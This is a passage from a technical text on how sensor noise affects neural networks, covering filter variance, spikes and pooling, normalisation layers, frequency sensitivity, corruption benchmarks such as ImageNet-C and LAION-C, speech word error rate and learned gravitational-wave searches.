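
An averaging filter with weights $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ passes a variance of $(1 + 1 + 1.8)/2 = 1.9$. A differencing filter with weights $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ passes $(1 + 1 - 1.8)/2 = 0.1$. White noise of the same power gives 1 for both filters. So this coloured noise nearly doubles the error variance of an output that depends on overall brightness, and reduces the error variance of an output that depends on an edge by nine tenths.

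If a filter multiplies the amplitude of an image or recording at frequency $f$ by $H(f)$, the noise power at its output is the area under $|H(f)|^2 S(f)$, where $S(f)$ is the power spectral density (PSD) of the noise. Noise does most harm at frequencies where both its power and the network's sensitivity are high.

For a classifier, an error in the scores matters only when it changes the label. The margin $m$ is the lead of the top score over the runner-up. If $g$ is the gradient of the margin with respect to the input and the noise is Gaussian, the runner-up overtakes with probability of about

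$$\Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sqrt{g^{\top}\Sigma\, g}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Let the margin be 1 and let it respond to the two pixels through one of the filters above. White noise flips the label 16% of the time with either filter. The coloured noise flips it 23% of the time if the margin depends on the average, and 0.08% of the time if it depends on the difference.

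Alpha-stable noise has no covariance $\Sigma$ when $\alpha$ is below 2, but if the noise values are independent with dispersion $\gamma$, the weighted sum $\sum_j g_j n_j$ has dispersion $\gamma \sum_j |g_j|^{\alpha}$. For Gaussian noise ($\alpha = 2$), this depends on the sum of squared weights, so a filter with 100 weights of 0.1 passes as much noise as a filter with one weight of 1. For Cauchy noise ($\alpha = 1$), it depends on the sum of absolute weights, so the filter with 100 weights passes ten times as much noise as the filter with one. This is also why averaging does not reduce Cauchy noise.

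### Spikes, clipping and pooling

That rule still treats the network as linear, but a large spike can easily push it out of its linear range. The effect then depends on which parts of the network the spike passes through.

Clipping comes first in most image pipelines. On a scale from 0 to 1, a spike of 50 on a mid-grey pixel leaves the pixel at 1, an error of 0.5. Once spikes are large enough to be clipped, their size no longer matters, only the number of pixels they hit. The extreme case is salt-and-pepper noise, which sets randomly chosen pixels to black or white. Clipping also makes the noise depend on the signal, since a white pixel can only get darker.

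Some activation functions have a similar effect inside the network. A tanh unit, whose output stays between −1 and 1, has a slope of 1 at zero. If a spike raises its input from 0 to 10, the linear formula predicts that the output will change by 10, but it changes by only about 1. This limits the error, but the slope at 10 is almost zero, so the unit passes on almost no signal. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, so its output has no upper limit. It blocks negative spikes and passes positive ones in full. Even moderate noise then has a lopsided effect, as it does with clipping at black. If the clean input is zero, zero-mean noise raises the average output, whereas the linear formula predicts no average change.

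Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, usually two by two. The Jacobian at the clean image is zero for the other three values, so the linear formula assigns no effect to noise on them, even though a positive spike on any of them becomes the output. If 1% of the values in a layer carry such a spike, then after three rounds of two-by-two pooling each output covers 64 values, and the chance that at least one of them has a spike is $1 - 0.99^{64}$, or 47%. Average pooling would instead divide each spike by 64. These calculations omit the filters between the pooling layers, which spread or weaken spikes.

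### Normalisation layers

Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation, a layer that keeps activations on a standard scale. It replaces an activation $a$ with

$$\hat a = \frac{a - \mu}{\sqrt{v}},$$

then applies a learned scale and offset. During training, $\mu$ and $v$ are the mean and variance over the current batch of examples. The layer also keeps running averages of both, and it uses these fixed values after deployment.

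If noise during use raises the mean activation by $d$ and adds an independent variance $v_n$, normalising with the stored mean and variance gives activations with mean $d/\sqrt{v}$ and variance $1 + v_n/v$, instead of 0 and 1. For example, noise with $d = \sqrt{v}$ and $v_n = 3v$ gives the next layer inputs with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Zero-mean sensor noise can produce such a $d$ through the lopsided effect of ReLUs. The shift in the mean is the same for every image, so it pushes images of all classes in the same direction.

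The colour of the noise determines which channels it affects most. The two-pixel noise above adds a variance of 1.9 to a channel that averages the pixels and 0.1 to one that takes their difference, so rescaling the whole input cannot correct both. Re-estimating the statistics on the new data, which a later section covers, restores the scale of the activations but not their signal-to-noise ratio. In the example, noise still makes up three quarters of the variance.

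Transformers mostly use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and variance from the features of the current input, so it has no stored statistics to go out of date. However, one very large feature can shrink all the others. If 768 features have zero mean and unit variance and a spike raises one of them to 100, the variance over the features rises to about 14, and the layer shrinks the other 767 by a factor of 3.7. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) cites a finding by Bao and colleagues that would fit this effect. In CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, image corruptions shrink the variance of the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent images), so images of different things end up closer together. The citation does not establish that normalisation is the cause.

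### Which frequencies networks are sensitive to

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured the sensitivity of image classifiers one frequency at a time. Their test image is

$$\tilde X = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j},$$

where $U_{i,j}$ is a single wave pattern with a sum of squares of 1, $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$, and $v$ sets the strength. Because $v$ is the same for every pattern, each perturbation has the same power. They plotted the error rate for every horizontal and vertical frequency $(i,j)$ as a Fourier heat map. For very small $v$, the map would show how strongly the Jacobian responds to each frequency. The strengths they used were not that small. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the wave had a root-mean-square size of about 7% of the pixel range, and some frequencies cut accuracy to below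 30%.

Networks with ordinary training were sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet images from which they had removed nearly everything except high frequencies. The networks still reached over 50% accuracy, although people could barely see anything in the images. Fine detail therefore helps to predict the label, which might explain why training makes networks sensitive to it. Training on clean images also doesn't penalise a network for relying on detail that noise destroys.

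They then compared training methods on CIFAR-10-C, a test set of small photographs with artificial corruptions. Gaussian augmentation adds Gaussian noise to the training images, and adversarial training uses images with small changes chosen to cause errors. The last column is for a network with a fixed input filter that removes high frequencies. All figures are percentages of images labelled correctly.

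| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian augmentation | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter at input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 92.4 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 74.5 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 60.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 89.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 69.2 |

Both training methods improved accuracy on images with noise and blur, which mainly affect frequencies that are high relative to the content of natural images. They lowered accuracy on images with fog and reduced contrast, which mainly affect low frequencies. Gaussian augmentation raised the average accuracy over all 15 corruptions from 77% to 83%, but lowered accuracy on the contrast corruption by 25 percentage points.

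The filter column is the best evidence that frequency is the cause. That network was not trained on noise, yet it gained and lost accuracy on the same corruptions. On ImageNet, a filter that removed low frequencies reversed the pattern, raising accuracy on fog from 57% to 65% and lowering it on Gaussian noise from 45% to 40%. Yin and colleagues also tested Gaussian noise filtered to a narrow frequency band and rescaled to a fixed power. The network with ordinary training made less than half as many errors as the two others in the lowest band, but far more at high frequencies.

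But a spectrum does not fully describe a corruption. Yin and colleagues also made "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency, and trained a network on it. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, as expected, but its accuracy on the densest real fog corruption fell from 74% to 46%. Fog is a smooth veil that also weakens the picture behind it, and random noise with a matching PSD has neither property. Yin and colleagues suggest another reason: natural images have most of their content at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore high frequencies with little loss but cannot do without low ones.

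### Training on one noise and testing on another

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) tested whether robustness to one distortion carries over to others. People and networks sorted photographs into 16 categories such as dog, car and chair. The people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of pink noise that limited further processing in the brain. The experiments covered twelve kinds of distortion and included 82,880 human trials.

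People coped better than three standard networks with nearly all the distortions. The networks' mistakes were also spread very unevenly across the labels. Under strong uniform noise, which adds to each pixel a random value between two fixed limits, ResNet-152 labelled almost every picture a bottle. This could result from a shift that is the same for all images, such as outdated normalisation statistics produce, but Geirhos and colleagues did not examine the cause.

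Geirhos and colleagues next trained networks from scratch on distorted images. Each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed close to chance (6%) on uniform noise, and vice versa, although the two look much alike to people. Even when they trained one network on eight kinds of image and left out only uniform or only salt-and-pepper noise, its accuracy on the missing noise was 11 to 14%, compared with over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

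These results seem to conflict with the table above, where Gaussian augmentation raised accuracy on impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise from 54% to 83%. The difficulty of the tests probably explains much of the difference. Before adding uniform noise, Geirhos and colleagues converted the photographs to greyscale and reduced their contrast to 30%. Pixels then differ from mid-grey by at most 0.15, so the signal power is at most 0.0225. Uniform noise between −0.35 and 0.35 has a power of 0.041, which puts the signal-to-noise ratio below −2.6 decibels. The test therefore combined low contrast with heavy noise, whereas the broadly trained network had seen low contrast and salt-and-pepper noise only in separate pictures. The experiment shows that robustness can fail to transfer between two white noises, but not that it always fails to.

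### Transformers and large pretrained models

Yin et al. and Geirhos et al. worked with convolutional networks, but many current vision systems use vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and mix information between them through self-attention. *Beyond Compression* (2026), a study of how vision models represent different frequencies, cites earlier work that describes self-attention as a low-pass filter that weakens high frequencies further with each layer. This is a theoretical reason to expect transformers to resist high-frequency noise. However, attention smooths across patches, which are typically 14 or 16 pixels wide, and a first layer of learned weights processes the noise within each patch before any attention takes place.

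In practice the protection is weak. In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small vision transformers with DINOv2, a method that learns from unlabelled images, then fitted a simple classifier to the result. Accuracy fell from 73% on clean images to 22% on images with Gaussian noise.

Zhang and colleagues also provide the closest recent check on Gaussian augmentation. They trained a second transformer for equally long, with Gaussian noise in one random square of each image:

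| Test images | Without noise | With noise squares |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 21.7 | 48.7 |
| Impulse noise | 17.3 | 44.9 |
| Gaussian blur | 37.2 | 35.4 |
| Fog | 38.4 | 40.2 |
| Reduced contrast | 45.8 | 47.8 |

The gain at high frequencies reappears and again extends from Gaussian to impulse noise, but the loss on fog and contrast does not reappear. This does not refute Yin and colleagues, because most of each training image stayed clean and the network could still use fine detail. Some trade-offs remained. When Zhang and colleagues combined the noise squares with a schedule that begins on low-resolution images, the Fourier heat map still showed higher error in part of the middle-to-high range. In a larger transformer trained on the full ImageNet, the combined method needed less than half the computation of standard training but did not reproduce the average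 gain seen in the small model. Its average corruption error was 56.7%, against 56.5% for standard training.

CLIP has the same weakness at high frequencies as the older networks, according to *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), a paper on defending it against attacks. Small low-frequency changes barely moved CLIP's internal features, while changes at middle and high frequencies moved them a great deal. These changes were optimised to cause the largest shift. Random noise spreads over all directions in a band and usually does far less damage, so the result shows which frequencies CLIP is sensitive to, but not how much error sensor noise would cause.

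Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, tested Gaussian noise on Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. They found that about half of the answers changed whether the noise was filtered to low frequencies, filtered to high frequencies or left unfiltered, and concluded that the model is sensitive across the spectrum. But the comparison is flawed because they did not rescale the noise after filtering. A filter that keeps only the lower half of the frequency range in every direction keeps about 20% of the power of white noise. If low-frequency noise changed as many answers with less power, the model was more sensitive to low frequencies. The 50% figure is also surprisingly high, given that the noise had a standard deviation of at most 6% of the pixel range before filtering and that rotating the image changed only 12% of answers in the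 same study.

Another of their observations is safer because it does not depend on comparing bands. In the examples they plotted, the model's margin shrank steadily as the noise grew, even while the answer stayed the same. A test that counts only changed answers misses this loss. The larger model was also no more stable than the smaller one. At least one of several edits, such as shifts, rotations and text overlays, changed the answer for 38% of images in the 2-billion-parameter model and 48% in the 4-billion-parameter version. Those edits are not sensor noise, but the results give no reason to expect that larger models will be more robust to it.

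Geirhos and colleagues' results for matched noise also hold for transformers. In *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026), transformers trained and tested on the same Gaussian noise classified 83 to 85% of images correctly among 100 categories, even when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5.

Recent evidence on transfer between distortions is mixed. The noise squares of Zhang and colleagues helped against impulse noise, but in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) found little or no transfer between most pairs of natural image changes, though protection against one adversarial attack often extended to others. They recorded how a change such as motion blur altered the activations in a middle layer of a small convolutional network, added Gaussian noise with the same covariance to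 that layer, and retrained the later layers on clean images. Accuracy under strong motion blur was 64% with this noise, 30% without added noise, and 29% with uncorrelated noise of the same total variance, so the entire benefit came from the correlations.

Frequency sensitivity also varies too much between large models for one heat map to represent them all. *HAFI-VLM* (2026) compared CLIP, DINOv2 and a transformer trained on labelled images, and found that each had its own frequency profile across layers. The profiles stayed nearly the same over six test sets, so architecture and pretraining seem to determine them. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues showed eight open models faint noise patterns at different frequencies and asked whether a pattern was visible. Most were less sensitive than people at low frequencies,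 and some were more sensitive at high ones. The sensitivity curve of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL had a correlation of 0.86 with the human curve, compared with 0.31 for the 7-billion-parameter version. The wording of the question also changed the curves, so part of that difference may come from how the models process language. The test measures whether a model reports a pattern, not how much the pattern disturbs its recognition of something else.

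## Benchmarks that score robustness to noise

Networks are sensitive to different kinds of noise, so engineers need a common test to compare them. A corruption benchmark is a test set made by degrading clean, labelled data in defined ways and at graded severities. Engineers can run any trained model on it and report a single score. That score depends on which degradations the benchmark's designers chose, how severe they made them and how they combined the results.

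### ImageNet-C and its score

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known corruption benchmark. It applies 15 corruptions at five severities to the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, which gives 75 degraded copies of each. Three of the corruptions are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse) and four are blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom). The other eight are snow, frost, fog, changed brightness, changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on any of these 15 and supply four others for tuning.

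Let $E_{s,c}$ be the percentage of images that a network labels wrongly under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error compares it with the errors of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

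Suppose that AlexNet mislabels 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95% of images at the five severities of some corruption, and a newer network mislabels 30, 40, 55, 75 and 90%. The sums are 395 and 290, so the newer network's corruption error is 290/395, or 73%. If it had corruption errors of 80% and 60% on two other corruptions, its mean over the three would be 71%.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but it also gives more weight to the corruptions that AlexNet handled well. If AlexNet's average error is 90% under one corruption and 60% under another, an improvement of one percentage point counts 1.5 times as much under the second.

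A network can also lower its mCE just by making fewer mistakes on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative version, which subtracts the clean error from every term:

$$\frac{\sum_{s} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s} \left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}.$$

AlexNet's clean error is 43.5%. If the newer network in the example has a clean error of 23.9%, its relative corruption error is 170.5/177.5, or 96%, so nearly all of its apparent advantage came from its higher clean accuracy.

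ResNet-50, whose clean error is 23.9%, had an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%, so corruption raised its error slightly more than it raised AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two. However, the relative score penalises accurate networks. If a corruption were so strong that both networks mislabelled every image, ResNet-50 would score 76.1/56.5, or 135%, even though the two performed equally badly. DenseNet-121 is a clearer case of real robustness, because its clean error was higher than ResNet-50's (25.6%) but both its corruption scores were better, with an mCE of 73.4% and a relative mCE of 92.8%.

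### Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel

All three noise corruptions in ImageNet-C draw a separate random value for each pixel, so the noise is white, with equal power on average at every spatial frequency. The lowest quarter of the frequency range in each direction covers a sixteenth of the frequency plane and so contains only about 6% of the noise power. The noise scores therefore mainly measure sensitivity to fine grain. These corruptions hardly test coloured noise, such as the banding and colour offsets that cameras produce in the dark.

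Fog is the corruption closest to correlated noise, because the benchmark draws it as a smooth random cloud. But Yin and colleagues showed that a network can respond very differently to fog and to low-frequency noise. Saving the images as lightly compressed JPEGs alters the noise slightly, but this doesn't replace a test of correlated noise.

The benchmark also barely tests heavy tails. Impulse noise is the only heavy-tailed corruption of the three, and its severity changes only how many pixels the spikes hit. Networks also score similarly on all three tests. ResNet-50 scored 80, 82 and 83%, and none of the seven networks that Hendrycks and Dietterich compared had scores more than six points apart. Noise makes up a fifth of the mCE, so a network that halved its corruption error on all three tests, from about 82% to 41%, would lower its mCE by only 8 points. The next section examines whether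 success on synthetic noise carries over to photographs with real noise.

### Corruptions that models have already seen

When ImageNet-C appeared, most networks had trained on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs, so noise and blur were new to them. Many current models train on images collected from the web, and Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that these models have already seen most of the ImageNet-C corruptions. A high score may then reflect familiarity with the corruptions rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar ones.

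The LAION-C paper gives three kinds of evidence that its distortions are less familiar to web-trained models than those in ImageNet-C. Searching LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions easily turned up similar pictures. Recent models' scores on ImageNet-C have levelled off, while their scores on LAION-C still vary widely. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two image collections as a neural network represents them, was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C. The search is the most direct evidence, although it does not establish how much those pictures contributed to the scores. Difficulty is a weak sign of novelty, since a familiar distortion can also be hard.

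LAION-C has six deliberately artificial distortions at five strengths, applied to photographs in 16 categories. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, two general-purpose models from 2024 (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five strengths, for the best of the 18 models with detailed results and for the people:

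| Distortion | Change to the image | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small photographs of matching colour replace the tiles of a grid | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Glitched | Strips shift sideways and the colour channels separate | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Vertical lines | Short coloured line segments replace the picture | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Geometric shapes | Circles, squares and stars cover it | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
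| Stickers | Patches from other photographs cover it | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Alternate squares become lighter or darker | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |

Over all six distortions, the best vision model scored 67.5%, GPT-4o 54.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2% and the average person 47.0%. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%, and guessing would give 6%. Each person saw two of the distortions, so the best human score for each distortion is the highest among about six people. The models outperform people most where the task is least like ordinary recognition. At the highest strength, the stickers hide 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models identify it from the visible background.

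To check that the task was possible, they trained one of the models further on ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions. Its average score rose from 57% to 88%, which confirms that the distorted images contain enough information. The increase also demonstrates their complaint about ImageNet-C, because it came from prior exposure to the distortions.

None of the six distortions in LAION-C is sensor noise, so it cannot replace the noise part of ImageNet-C. A model may handle ordinary pixel noise well because its training data made that noise familiar, which is fine for an engineer whose camera produces such noise but becomes a problem when someone uses the score to predict performance on noise that is rare on the web, such as radar clutter or raw sensor banding. The choice of benchmark also affects which model looks better. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C,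 the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so they disagreed on the order of about one pair of models in six.

### Models that answer questions about images

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) extended the approach to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. Their 49 image changes give 133 conditions, because 42 come at three severities and seven are either on or off, such as turning the picture upside down. The main results cover nine of the models on 869 questions from MMBench, which depend heavily on the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which require more expert reasoning.

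These are the average drops in accuracy on MMBench, in percentage points, at low, middle and high severity:

| Change | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 0.6, 2.2, 5.1 | 3.3, 6.0, 12.4 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 |
| Glass blur | 7.0, 5.6, 4.1 | 9.8, 8.3, 7.1 |
| Upsampling | 2.3, 13.1, 28.7 | 3.8, 17.6, 30.6 |

Upsampling, one of the benchmark's image-resizing operations, lowered every model's MMBench score more than any other change did, in one case by 34 points. Noise had a smaller effect, which varied by model family. Strong shot noise lowered Gemma 3's score by 12.9 points and Molmo2's by 5.6. Model size did not explain the differences, since Gemma 3 has more parameters than either Molmo2 model.

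Saxena and colleagues conclude that severity is a poor guide to harm, partly because weak glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points on average and strong darkening by only 1.6. This comparison is poor evidence because the designers set the severity scale separately for each change, so "low" for one has no fixed relation to "high" for another. Comparing severities within a single change is a better test. Harm rose steadily with severity for shot noise and upsampling but fell for glass blur, where the low setting did more damage than the high one in all four families. Glass blur shuffles nearby pixels and also smooths the image, so stronger smoothing may hide some of the shuffling.

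They also counted how often the three drops failed to rise in order, and described the rate as substantial. They attributed these reversals to the models rather than to chance, because fixed random seeds make every run repeatable. But a different sample of questions could reverse a small difference. If a change has no real effect, its three drops come in random order, and five of the six possible orders count as reversals. A benchmark with many harmless changes will therefore show many reversals even if the drops for every harmful change rise in order.

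A model can sometimes answer correctly without seeing the image, which makes it appear robust. To allow for this, Saxena and colleagues measured each model's visual gain, its accuracy with clean images minus its accuracy with no images. The average gain was 46.7 points on MMBench and only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. They divided the drop in accuracy under corruption by this gain to get a relative corruption error, which differs from the one Hendrycks and Dietterich defined. This measure can reverse a ranking based on mCE. The 8-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3.5 and Molmo2 are an example. On MMMU-Pro, InternVL3.5 gave more correct answers throughout and had the better mCE, 89.1% against 100%. But it lost 16.5% of its visual gain under corruption on average, compared with 1.0% for Molmo2, which had gained little from the images.

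### Measuring stability without labels

Hendrycks and Dietterich made a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, to measure how often small changes to an image alter the label a network predicts, whether or not that label is correct. Adding batch normalisation to one network made its labels less stable on ImageNet-P but lowered its error on ImageNet-C, so stability and accuracy under corruption are separate properties.

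In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured stability one step earlier, in the embedding. They studied four CLIP models from OpenAI and two DINOv2 models from Meta. For each image, they applied a change at five strengths, computed the embeddings, scaled them to length 1 and found the smallest ball that contains them all. The ball's radius is 0 if the embedding never moves and cannot exceed 1. If two embeddings determine the ball, a radius of 0.1 means they are about 11 degrees apart.

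Transformers were more stable than convolutional networks of similar size under all nine changes, including Gaussian noise. Larger CLIP models were generally less stable, while the larger DINOv2 model was more stable. Neither training method was better under every change. Under JPEG compression, the average radius on ImageNet was 0.038 for DINOv2 and 0.084 for a CLIP model of the same design, but under defocus blur it was 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP.

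Liu and colleagues also found that, for a given classifier, accuracy fell almost linearly as the radius grew, so they could predict accuracy on one half of a dataset from a line fitted to the other half. Comparing radii between models is riskier because the measure does not account for how far apart the embeddings of different objects are. For example, a model that gave every image the same embedding would have a perfect radius of 0 but could not tell objects apart.

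In tests by Liu and colleagues, Gaussian noise lowered the ImageNet accuracy of a CLIP classifier from 68.4% to 66.0%, and that of a DINOv2 classifier from 86.6% to 85.7%. Glass blur lowered the same CLIP classifier's accuracy by 9.4 points. The drops under noise are much smaller than the fall from 73% to 22% that Zhang and colleagues found for a small DINOv2 transformer, but the two studies differ greatly in model size, training data and tests. Liu and colleagues averaged over strengths that they chose to represent realistic image editing, so "accuracy under Gaussian noise" is hard to interpret without the noise strength.

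### Speech in noise

The usual measure for speech recognisers is the word error rate,

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words and $N$ is the number of words actually spoken. Insertions can push it above 100%. Engineers plot it against the SNR. To make a test recording at a chosen SNR of $q$ decibels, they multiply the noise by

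$$g = \sqrt{\frac{P_s}{P_n\,10^{q/10}}}$$

before adding it to the speech, where $P_s$ and $P_n$ are the original powers of speech and noise. At 0 decibels the two are equally strong. The curve applies only to the type of noise in the test. A low rumble at 0 decibels leaves most of the frequencies that distinguish consonants clear, whereas a crowd of voices covers them.

Word error rate counts every word error equally. If a recogniser turns "the film was not good" into "the film was good", it gets only one word in five wrong but reverses the meaning. For systems that act on speech, accuracy on the final task is often more informative.

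Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, compared pipelines, in which a recogniser transcribes speech and a language model answers from the text, with end-to-end models, which take in the sound directly, on such tasks. Billa added babble from several talkers to synthetic speech at 15, 10, 5 and 0 decibels. One task was to decide whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. On clean speech, the end-to-end model Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 90.4%, two points more than a pipeline combining the recogniser Whisper-large-v3 with the language model Qwen2.5-7B. At 0 decibels, Gemini's accuracy fell to 80.2%, while the pipeline lost only 2.6 points and finished 5.6 points ahead.

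The reversal was part of a wider pattern. On the sentiment task and a test of common-sense questions, the end-to-end models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points at 0 decibels, whereas the pipeline lost at most 4.2 points on any task that can be solved from a transcript. Billa credits Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of varied audio, which is plausible but concerns the training data more than the choice between pipeline and end-to-end design. The result shows that the ranking of systems can change with the SNR, but it does not rank today's systems, because the noise tests used only two synthetic voices and one kind of noise, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is no longer current.

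### What an average score hides

An average over severities can hide the same kind of reversal. In the ImageNet-C example, the newer network's errors of 30, 40, 55, 75 and 90% added up to 290. A second network with errors of 24, 30, 50, 90 and 96% has the same total and therefore the same corruption error. The second network is better in light noise and worse in heavy noise, so the choice between them depends on the system's operating conditions.

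Averaging over types of corruption requires choosing how to weight them. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness in principle as expected accuracy when corruptions occur as often as they do in the real world, but the mCE weights all 15 equally. Images from a night-time security camera, for example, are constantly noisy but almost never have zoom blur. The benchmarks also apply one corruption at a time, although images of dark scenes usually combine noise with low contrast, the mixture on which Geirhos and colleagues' networks did so badly.

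Rare, large failures barely change the mean. Multiplying Saxena and colleagues' average relative error by the visual gain gives the average drop on MMBench, which was about 2.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter Molmo2 and 3.5 for the 4-billion-parameter InternVL3.5. Molmo2 had the smaller average drop but the larger worst drop, at 33.9 points compared with 30.5 for InternVL3.5. Saxena and colleagues therefore also report the worst case and the share of conditions in which a model lost more than a tenth of its clean accuracy, which was 13 of 133 for InternVL3.5. Even these figures average over images and random draws of the noise within each condition, so measuring failures that occur once in many thousands of readings requires the tail measures covered in a later section.

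## Whether tests with synthetic noise predict results with real noise

Corruption benchmarks such as ImageNet-C test a network on synthetic noise, but engineers want to know how it will cope with noise from a real sensor. Researchers have compared the two directly in gravitational-wave astronomy and driving. Results from recordings of real snowfall contradict the usual simulations.

### Gravitational waves in simulated and real noise

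When two black holes spiral together and merge, they send out gravitational waves, which stretch and squeeze distances on Earth by a tiny fraction. The two LIGO observatories in the United States record these changes as a pair of noisy time series. Astronomers usually look for mergers by matched filtering, in which a program slides many computed waveforms, called templates, along the data and reports when one fits well. For a known waveform in stationary Gaussian noise, no other linear filter does better than a matched filter.

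Schäfer, Zelenka and colleagues (2022), in *MLGWSC-1*, report a public challenge that compared four learned searches with two conventional ones on four test sets, each a month long:

| Set | Noise | Signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gaussian, with one smooth and known PSD | Black holes without spin, lasting about 1 second |
| 2 | Gaussian, with a PSD measured from real data | Spinning black holes, lasting up to 20 seconds |
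| 3 | Gaussian, with the PSD changing between stretches of data | As in set 2, but with spins in any direction |
| 4 | Real LIGO noise from 2019 | As in set 3 |

Each set has two versions, one with noise alone and one with the same noise plus a simulated merger roughly every 27 seconds. The noise-only version gives the false-alarm rate, which is the number of false detections above a threshold divided by the recording time. The other version gives the signals that score above the same threshold, and from these the organisers estimated the volume of space that a search covers:

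$$V \approx \frac{V_{\max}}{N}\sum_{\text{found}} \left(\frac{M_i}{M_{\max}}\right)^{5/2}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of simulated mergers, $V_{\max}$ is the volume of the largest sphere in which the organisers placed them, and $M_i$ is the chirp mass, a combination of the two masses that largely determines the signal's strength. The weights are necessary because the organisers placed heavier pairs, which produce stronger signals, at greater distances. The sensitive distance is the radius of a sphere with volume $V$.

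At one false alarm a month, the best learned search reached 95% of the sensitive distance of PyCBC, the matched-filter search, in the Gaussian noise of set 1. In real noise, the best one reached 70%. Volume grows as the cube of distance, so if mergers are spread evenly through space, the best learned search would find about 86% as many mergers as PyCBC in the Gaussian noise and about 34% as many in real noise.

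But the two percentages belong to different networks. A network from Jena led the learned searches in all three simulated sets, and one from Thessaloniki led in real noise. Sets 3 and 4 give the cleanest comparison because their signals follow the same distribution. These are the two networks' sensitive distances as percentages of PyCBC's:

| False alarms a month | Jena, simulated | Jena, real | Thessaloniki, simulated | Thessaloniki, real |
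|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.6 | 15.0 | 94.9 | 93.4 |
| 10 | 96.8 | 0 | 91.7 | 87.0 |
| 1 | 94.3 | 0 | 78.7 | 70.7 |

The Jena network's distance of zero at ten false alarms a month means that about ten stretches of pure noise scored higher than all of the roughly 96,000 simulated mergers. The Thessaloniki network lost only a little distance, most of it at the lowest false-alarm rate. Among the four learned searches, three of the six pairs changed order between sets 3 and 4 at one false alarm a month. One network's distance rose from 356 to 650 megaparsecs (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light-years). The simulated test therefore predicted one network's result fairly well but was no help in choosing between networks.

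### Glitches and drifting spectra

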